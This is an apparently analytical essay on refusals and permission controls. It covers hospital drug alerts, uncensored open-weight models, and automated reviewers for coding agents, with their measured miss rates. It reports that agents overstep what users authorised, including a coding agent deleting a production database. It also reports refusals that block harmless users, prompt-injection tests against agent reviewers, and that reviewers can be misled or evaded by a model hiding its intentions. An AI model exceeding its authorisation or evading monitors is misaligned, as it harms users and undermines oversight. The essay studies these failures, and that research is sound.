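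Users may be wrong about why they abandon a chatbot. Many said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 responses from several generations of GPT models and found no change in empathy, but it did find a change in the balance between caution and engagement, such as how readily a model gave advice. If those scores are right, a customer who left because of stricter safety behaviour might say in an exit survey that the chatbot had become cold.

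Downloads provide some evidence of demand for models with fewer refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models, whose makers had weakened or removed the refusals, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They made up less than 2% of the more than 700,000 language models there. The number of new uncensored models grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

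The uncensored models were downloaded about 179 million times, an average of 15,461 each, but a few popular models raise the average. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. The number of people involved is unknown, because one person can download many models and automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. Some of those people may be safety researchers, and others may never have been refused by a hosted chatbot.

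*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a different search and found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories related to removing guardrails. Only 3,471 of these held original uncensored models, and many of the others were compressed copies or combinations of existing models. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. People who install one of these applications may get weaker guardrails without choosing them.

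Employees can also turn from a restricted chatbot to one their employer has not approved. In a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Some had uploaded sensitive company information to free public tools. The survey also found that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

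The announcement also says that 57% of employees hide their use of AI. That figure probably covers only employees who use AI, because if it were a share of all employees, almost everyone who used AI would be hiding it. The figure for breaking policy may also cover only AI users. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the other 60% may have broken a broader rule, such as one on confidential data.

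None of this shows that employees turned to public chatbots because of refusals. They may have done so because their employer provided no chatbot, or because the approved one was slow or out of date. A survey reported by IT Brief Australia offers slightly better evidence, since 44% of Australian respondents said they had used AI to work around limitations in company-approved tools. But those limitations may have been missing features rather than refusals.

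### When giving up is the intended result

Switching off permission prompts removes the protection no matter which developer does it. A refusal, however, is meant to make some people give up, so whether giving up counts as a failure depends on what the person wanted.

| After the refusal, the person | With a harmless aim | Seeking harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the request | Unintended: loses useful help | Intended |
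| Rephrases it and gets an answer | Misunderstanding cleared up, at some cost in time | The guardrail has failed |
| Gets the answer from another model | Gets help, but the provider may lose a customer | This provider avoids helping, but the harm may still occur |
| Stops using the chatbot altogether | Unintended: loses help with other tasks too | Intended, unless another model helps |

An overall abandonment rate combines the two columns, so it can rise when a guardrail improves. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 people in a month, 900 with harmless aims and 100 seeking harmful help. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second give up on the chatbot, it loses 330 people, or 33% of those it refused. The provider then makes the guardrail more precise, so it refuses only 100 people with harmless aims and the same 100 seeking harmful help. If people react as before, 90 of the 200 give up,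 or 45%. The rate has risen by 12 percentage points, although the number of people with harmless aims who give up has fallen from 270 to 30.

The provider would learn more by measuring what share of all users in each group gave up. If the chatbot had 100,000 users with harmless aims, the share wrongly driven away would have fallen from 2.7 to 0.3 per 1,000. The provider would also need to know what the people seeking harmful help did next. If half of the 60 who gave up then got the same help from an uncensored model, the guardrail prevented harm in at most 30 cases.

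The two groups are hard to tell apart because their requests can look the same. Zheng and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that could come from either. Moderation scores don't reliably separate them, because the tool can miss a harmful purpose or flag a novelist's request. In Kireyev's results for GPT-4o, a refusal reduced further messages by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but by only 2.9 points in a collection chosen for its risky requests. The gap might arise because people with harmful aims are more persistent, but the collections also differed in other ways, and the gap could be due to chance.

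Users can explain what they wanted when a chatbot misjudges them. One user told Tang and colleagues that when he was chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another was thinking about the ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot told her that it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do. A provider could ask a random sample of users whose requests were refused about their aims, although those seeking harmful help would have good reason to lie. Reviewers who read the whole conversation might be more accurate than a score based on one message.

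People can change their minds about refusals meant to protect them. One interviewee was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later said it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. Tang and colleagues also asked their 53 survey participants, 21 of whom were mental health professionals, to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The ratings averaged 3.49 for the effect within the first few hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer. Most of the examples came from news reports and online discussions of bad experiences, so the averages don't describe refusals in general, but they suggest that surveying people right after a refusal could make it look more harmful than they would later judge it to be.

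## Ways to reduce friction without losing the protection

Partial compliance softens a chatbot's refusals but doesn't reduce their number. Designers can also change how often a control interrupts people, how hard each interruption is to get past, or who has to respond to it. To compare these changes, let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that arise while the control is on, and *d* the share of those that the control or the person responding to it stops. The share of all dangerous actions stopped is then

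*s* × *d*

Cutting interruptions may raise *s*, because people have less reason to switch the control off, but it lowers *d* if some of the interruptions removed were warranted. Making interruptions harder to get past may raise *d* and lower *s*. An automated reviewer can change both *s* and *d*.

### Fewer interruptions

Hospitals can cut interruptions by sorting drug alerts into tiers and stopping the doctor only for the serious ones. In 2006, Shah and colleagues reported on prescribing software that did this in 31 Boston-area practices. Over six months it produced 18,115 alerts. It interrupted clinicians for the 5,182 (29%) that concerned the most serious risks and displayed the rest without stopping their work. Clinicians accepted 67% of the interrupting alerts, a far higher rate than most hospitals report.

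The study had no comparison group, so the 67% acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians paid more attention. If the software had interrupted them for all 18,115 alerts and they had accepted the same 3,470 or so, the rate would have been 19%. Tiering still spared them almost 13,000 interruptions. Any loss of safety depends on how many of the quieter alerts mattered and went unread. Quieter alerts may still be useful, since doctors in Seoul changed about 38% of the orders that had only a line of text beneath them.

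Many of the remaining overrides seem to have been sensible. *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a summary of the study, lists clinicians' reasons, including moving a patient from one drug to another (42%) and long-term treatment with the same combination (21%). Software that checked the patient's record for long-term treatment could have skipped some of those alerts too.

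*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts from two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One centre presented alerts differently according to their severity, and the other did not.

| | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
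| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The tiered system used a hard stop for the most severe alerts, so doctors could not go ahead with the order, and the 100% is not evidence that they paid attention. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative because doctors could override those at both centres. The overall rates match the rates for moderate alerts, probably because there were too few of the most severe alerts to make a difference.

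The centres may have differed in their staff, patients or software, so tiering may not explain the whole gap. Doctors at the centre without tiers also accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones, so they were not dismissing every alert by reflex, but they still overrode two-thirds of the alerts for the most dangerous combinations. Tiering has not solved the problem in general, and in 2026 Alruwaili and colleagues still put override rates for interaction alerts above 90%.

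### Stronger interruptions

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that fell between a hard stop, which removes the doctor's choice, and a soft stop, which only warns. According to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, this "nearly hard stop" blocked an order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed it. The alert was for orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

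The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the new-alert group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

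Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine's announcement says none of the four patients were harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

The trial's main measure could count both prevented mistakes and delays in necessary treatment as desired responses. If clinicians in the new-alert group would otherwise have responded like the comparison group, the alert prevented about 85 additional reorders, or 21 for each known delay. If a delay were as harmful as a serious bleed, the alert would do more good than harm only if more than about 5% of the prevented reorders would have caused a serious bleed. The trial was too small to measure that rate.

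At the time of the announcement, a pharmacist at Penn's hospitals would call when someone ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason.

Forcing people to respond to an alert is not enough by itself. In a companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), clinicians had to answer an alert about taking warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. They gave the desired response to 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% for an ordinary alert they could ignore, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two trials concerned different drugs, but together they suggest that an extra click adds friction but changes few decisions, while a serious obstacle changes decisions, including some correct ones.

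Most studies of drug alerts report only the benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all found that alerts improved prescribing. One exception was an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. Surgical-site infections increased after the alert was introduced.

#### Warnings about deceptive agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three strengths of warning on people working with AI agents. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email. They didn't know that an attack had corrupted the agent's information, memory or tools, so it misled them or acted against their interests.

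One group of participants saw a disclaimer at the start, and a second saw a small warning beside every answer. A third was interrupted by a dialog box when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing. People noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20% with the warning beside every answer and 25% with the dialog box. The share who correctly identified the problem rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the dialog box.

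The interruption helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the interruption for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. It rose less for travel bookings (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%). Each interruption figure probably comes from about 20 people, so it is rough.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of interrupting people. Li and colleagues counted anyone who later said "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual, and a dialog box about suspicious output is itself unusual. They also don't report how people responded to false alarms, which would be common in real use. The paper describes balanced random groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the overall rate it reports, 14.1%, fits only the second set.

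Participants who saw the interruption rated the system as the most pleasant, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that people welcome this kind of friction. But within that group, those who missed the attack gave higher ratings (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). Some said the warnings made them feel safer. People may leave a warning on because it reassures them, even when it has failed to keep them from being deceived.

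Making agents' work easier to check may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's actions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer doesn't depend on the user's attention. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits one, runs the test and then tries to post the results on a public website. Auto mode handles these actions in different ways.

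In auto mode, the software first checks each action against a fixed list of harmless actions and the user's own rules. The agent can read and search files immediately because neither changes anything. Narrow allow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", are suspended until the user leaves auto mode.

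Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect these changes through version control, software that keeps a history of the code.

The test command and the attempt to post the results go to a classifier, a language model instructed to judge actions. In stage one, it answers only whether to block the action, and it is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model gets the same information in stage two and reasons through the case before deciding.

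The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, including irreversible deletions, sending private data elsewhere and switching off logs. They also contain exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. An action isn't authorised just because it relates to the user's goal, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to change anything.

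The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and malicious instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, if an agent tries to cancel a particular computing job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds signs of an attack. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

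The agent handles most blocks itself. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, it stops at that point instead.

The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user with a legitimate reason to do one of these has to run the command themselves or leave auto mode. This carries a risk similar to that of the hospital's hard stop, and a developer who leaves auto mode for one necessary action may not return to it.

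### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested the two stages on ordinary actions by its employees, on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On the 52 real cases, stage one alone catches 93.4% and both stages together catch 83%. The full system would still stop more harm overall if the extra false alarms from using stage one alone led users to move more than about 11% of the dangerous work out of auto mode.

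The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite its shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is clearly better for people who had bypassed approval, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

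Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, catching about half of those it had previously missed and newly missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't describe the miss rate in everyday use.

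*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The test tasks deliberately left it unclear how much the user had authorised. According to BestHub, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Some of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier, so the failures were partly due to the choice of which actions to review.

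The 81% and 17% figures come from different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues concentrated on situations where consent is hardest to judge, which is also where Anthropic found most of the classifier's mistakes. Someone had noticed all 52 of the real cases, so they may have been easier to recognise. When a developer gives vague instructions, more than 17% of overreach will probably get through, though Anthropic has changed the system since the April 2026 test.

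### The reviewers in Codex and Kiro

When Codex needs to act outside its sandbox, OpenAI's Auto-review has a separate agent consider the user's intentions, the security policy and the likely consequences. Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the two roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. They report that with Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

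Kiro's reviewer, "Approve for me", can run an action, block it, or refer it to the user in uncertain cases. The user's own rules take priority, including rules to always ask about a particular action. Giri and Raina report that in one week of use inside Amazon, rules handled about 70% of actions and the reviewer about 30%. The reviewer referred roughly 2% of the actions it handled to the user, or 0.6% of all actions. Kiro had previously prompted users on 15.8% of actions in command-line sessions. The true reduction may be smaller than these figures suggest, because they come from different samples and the 0.6% excludes prompts that users' own rules required.

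| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro Approve for me |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions not covered by rules or a safe list, except edits to project files | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Actions not covered by the user's rules |
| When the user takes over | Repeated blocks, or when the agent asks | When the agent finds no safer way, among other cases | When the reviewer is unsure, or after three blocked steps in a row |
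| Published miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases | None |

The miss rates in the table don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because artificial cases may be easier than real ones. In OpenAI's test of malicious instructions, the reviewer denied 99.3% of attempts to run outside code or leak data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. OpenAI says many of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny. It also warns that its testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer can't reliably stop a model that hides its intentions.

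Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each, using malicious instructions hidden in content that the agents read. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, but the test shows little about what auto mode added, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

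A perfect score on 72 attacks also doesn't mean that other attacks will fail. Later that August, a security researcher reported that an attack outside that set worked in three or four of five attempts, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring actual harm. Among sessions its monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The comparison included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated each session's severity from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counted as serious, and separately rated how clearly the user had asked for the action. The difference appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

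Grading only flagged sessions doesn't measure the overall rate of harm, and it may have favoured auto mode. If the monitoring tended to flag sessions where the classifier had just blocked something dangerous, it would have added many harmless sessions to auto mode's total, lowering the percentage that involved harm. Anthropic doesn't describe how the monitoring flagged sessions.

At least some users save manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. Suppose serious harm occurred in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode people used. If work on live systems made up 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the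 flagged auto-mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic's.

A fairer test would randomly assign willing users to a mode for each session and grade a random sample of all sessions as well as the flagged ones. Serious harm is rare, so the study would have to be large, but Anthropic has enough users to run it.

### Fewer prompts, less supervision

The main argument for automated reviewers is that people will leave them on. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, even perfect manual review in the other sessions would have stopped only 75% of them. An automated reviewer that catches 83% would stop more, as long as it was on for more than about 90% of dangerous actions. Manual review is also far from perfect, judging by the paid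 testers who caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

The result changes if the classifier detects only 19% of dangerous actions, as it did in the test by Ji and colleagues. It would then do worse than manual approval, even if 25% of sessions ran in bypass mode and users caught just over a quarter of the dangerous actions they saw in the other sessions.

None of the three companies has reported whether fewer people bypass approval now that they have an alternative. Vorwerck says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, and the Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand says auto mode is better than bypassing permissions. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, though, and a longer gap between prompts doesn't show that fewer people bypass approval. People who had already set a different default mode kept it.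 Kiro's reviewer is off by default, and users pay for the actions it reviews, whereas skipping approval costs nothing extra. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code users for the classifier in August.

Blocks could still annoy people, but they seem uncommon. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May contained at least one, which is what you would expect if 0.4% of actions were blocked and each session had about 26 actions. Most blocks go to the agent rather than the user, so they probably cause less abandonment than the same number of prompts would.

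Moving decisions to a classifier can also make errors more uniform. Developers who approve actions by hand make different mistakes from one another, but a classifier that misclassifies one kind of request may do so for every user, and an attacker who finds a weakness could exploit it widely. But the company can correct the classifier for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests, which is easier than making thousands of tired developers more attentive.

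Users also lose a running account of what the agent is doing. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them occasionally. He left one agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Reviewing those changes can reveal bad code, but it may not show that the agent sent a message or altered a database overnight.

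Some users keep a few prompts for actions they care about, much as hospitals interrupt staff only for severe alerts. The Nuro engineer approves each review comment before Claude posts it to colleagues. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Developers could also focus their review on the agent's plans, which they reject far more often than single actions, though the agent may not follow a plan they approve.

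By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Unattended sessions and a configuration for American health-privacy rules still started with manual approval. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Its published safety results cover only Claude Code. Developers there can undo many of the agent's unreviewed edits through version control, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be undone that way.

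## How far findings from other controls carry over to language-model guardrails

Few studies have followed people's responses to permission prompts or refusals for long, so designers often reason from older controls. Wang and colleagues, for example, compare approval fatigue in coding agents with browser security, where they say users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. An argument of this kind has three premises:

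1. The same human mechanism, such as habituation, is at work in both places.
2. The conditions that strengthen or weaken it are alike.
3. Both fields measure the outcome in the same way.

An estimate from one field should apply in the other if all three conditions hold. Otherwise it needs an adjustment, which often nobody has the information to make.

### When a result can move to a new population

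Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can move a result like this. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population by combining experiments done elsewhere with ordinary observations of that population. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

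effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers in that group)

A software company could weight an experiment's results by its own mix of new and experienced developers. Suppose an experiment finds that halving the number of approval prompts raises the share of dangerous commands that developers deny by 10 percentage points among people new to coding agents and by 2 points among experienced users. The average gain would be 8.4 points at a company where 80% of developers are new to agents, and 4.4 points at one where 30% are.

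This works only if the effect within each group is the same at both companies. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the effect can differ when researchers group people by a stand-in for what matters, such as language proficiency instead of age. If New Yorkers reach a given level of proficiency at a younger age, people at the same level in the two cities will differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. A software company that groups developers by job title could make the same mistake, because its senior developers may have only just started using agents.

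Simple reweighting also fails for anything the treatment changes. Developers who see fewer prompts may spend longer on each, so a company can't weight the results by how long its developers spent on each prompt before the change. It would have to know how the change affected that time among its own developers.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Researchers assume the unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. If they have to mark every mechanism, they can't apply the old experiment's results to the other population.

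Hospitals and coding agents differ in many ways that could affect whether a finding carries over. Most of the hospital evidence is also not experimental. The 30% fall in acceptance per extra reminder at the New York clinics is an association found by comparing clinicians, and reweighting the data to resemble users of coding agents can't show that the extra reminders caused the fall.

### How the conditions compare

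| | Medical alerts | Browser warnings | Agent permission prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 5,000 a year for a typical clinician in the New York clinics | Occasional, depending on the sites visited | Dozens or hundreds a day, according to Anthropic |
| Share of true dangers | Small for allergies; studies disagree about interactions | Nearly all malware and phishing warnings; few certificate warnings | Unknown, probably very small |
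| Switching off | Usually the hospital's decision | Mostly one warning at a time | One setting or command |
| Who bears the harm | The patient | The user or their bank | The developer, colleagues, employer or customers |
| Feedback after a mistake | Often late and hard to trace to the alert | Often late | Immediate for a deleted file, perhaps never for a leaked password |
| Substitutes | Few, since doctors use the hospital's software | Other free browsers | Other agents, sandboxes and automated reviewers |
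| Speed of product change | Years | Months | Weeks |

A developer who answered 100 prompts a day would see as many in ten weeks as a New York clinician sees in a year. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turn off approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a single session.

Developers can also switch tools more easily than doctors can. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 91% used at least two coding agents or similar tools and 74% used at least three. A doctor who dislikes the hospital's alerts can't prescribe with other software, so hospital data are almost no use for estimating how many people would switch if they could.

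Language-model guardrails are more like medical alerts than browser warnings in that a mistake can harm someone other than the user. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because its sandbox gave it too much access. Such an incident can harm customers who never saw a prompt, much as an ignored drug alert can harm a patient.

More frequent prompts probably make users of coding agents less attentive, but those users learn from a deleted file sooner than a clinician learns from a drug reaction that appears a week later. A hospital's override rate could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for coding agents.

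Doctors and developers have also done different amounts of thinking before a control interrupts them. A drug alert appears when a doctor has just chosen an order, so a doctor who dismisses it unread has at least thought about the drug. When a developer approves a permission prompt unread, perhaps nobody has considered the action at all, because the agent chose it.

### Is the same mechanism at work?

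*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the longest field study of people supervising coding agents. It followed 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each person reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

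Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest. Yu and colleagues argue that this drop points to habituation, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

Comments are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, because a reviewer who reads better code with the same care will find less to criticise. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether their code improved. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

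*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up using the same data, reports that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. That counts somewhat against the explanation that agents got better over time, but experience and date are hard to separate because a person's tenth review always comes later than their first. The paper had also predicted that comments would become more perfunctory before approvals rose, but half of the comments contained 11 words or fewer, too little text for many word-based measures of effort.

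Even if habituation explains the trend, people may not get used to permission prompts in the same way. A pull request can wait for hours while reviewers discuss it, but a permission prompt stops the agent until someone answers. Reviewers approved about a third of the pull requests, compared with 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code.

Doctors and developers may also respond differently to danger. Emergency doctors in Seoul overrode fewer alerts for sicker patients. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. If their answers are accurate, the developers with more at stake were less careful, unlike the doctors. But the survey measured the stakes of each developer's project,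 not of each action, and people on safety-critical projects may differ in other ways, such as how much they use agents.

Developers seem to review some agent actions more closely than others. 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for connections to the internet or outside services. Judgement, habit and overload may all affect the same person's answers, and the mix could differ between hospitals and software companies.

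### Why similar percentages may be a coincidence

Doctors at the Birmingham hospital overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. These similar rates may not reflect the same behaviour, because each depends both on how often the control interrupts people for something harmless and on what people do when the danger is real.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 drug alerts deserve action. A doctor acts on 30 of those 300 and overrides the other 970 alerts. A developer sees 1,000 permission prompts, one of them for a dangerous action, and denies that action along with 29 harmless but clumsy ones. Both proceed 97% of the time, but the doctor catches 10% of the dangers and the developer catches all of them.

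Detection rates can be as misleading to compare as approval rates, because they vary greatly even among studies of agents. People in Yan's experiment who had to approve or deny every action blocked 60% of the agent's overreach, while Anthropic's testers, who had to spot one dangerous command among routine ones, caught 13.6%. Given that difference, an estimate from a hospital is unlikely to match the results for agents any more closely.

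### Direction, shape and number

An older study can support three claims. The weakest is that people scrutinize each prompt less when they see more of them. A stronger one is that their scrutiny falls in a particular way, such as steadily or all at once. The strongest is that it falls by a particular amount.

#### Direction

Evidence from several fields supports the direction of the effect, that people pay less attention as messages and alerts accumulate. Besides their own results, Ancker and colleagues cite two other studies. In one, on public-health messages sent by email, fax or text, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. In the other, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous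 commands late in their sessions.

The evidence is not entirely consistent. Ancker and colleagues cite both the 2006 review and a later study of drug-interaction alerts that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Yan's participants blocked no more overreach with 10 prompts than with 18. The study of public-health messages measured memory rather than the ability to judge whether an action is safe. Still, adding prompts probably reduces the scrutiny each one gets in most cases, especially when the increase is large.

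#### Shape

The shape of the change over time is much less certain, because each study found a different one over a different period. In brain scans, the response to a warning dropped sharply at the second exposure and partly recovered overnight. At a Seoul hospital, the override rate stayed level for about a year before it rose. Approval of agents' pull requests climbed unevenly over months. In the New York clinics, acceptance fell by 30% for each extra reminder. But that figure comes from a statistical model in which every extra reminder has the same proportional effect, so it doesn't show that the real decline followed that pattern.

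What a designer should do depends on how attention declines over repeated prompts. If most attention disappears by the second prompt, cutting the number of prompts from 40 to 20 will achieve little, and changing how they look may help more. Keeping sessions below 25 prompts could solve most of the problem if attention holds up for the first 25 and then collapses.

#### Number

Exact numbers from other controls are the findings least likely to carry over to language-model guardrails, and they can also be misreported. The figure of more than 90% for users clicking through certificate warnings is far above the rates in the large field study of browsers, which were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Ancker and colleagues report that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell by about 2.7% a week, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That drop works out at only about 1% a week, whereas a steady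 weekly fall of 2.7% would have left the response rate at 19%.

### A model of the tired reviewer

Some researchers have built the direction into models of agent oversight. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who reviews an agent's risky actions and becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action after *ℓ* reviews:

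*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to miss dangerous actions. Each review after that lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. If *C* is 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because it scored too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions the reviewer should see.

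| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises as the reviewer sees more actions, then falls once the fatigue from extra reviews outweighs their benefit. When Turan left out fatigue and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost every action.

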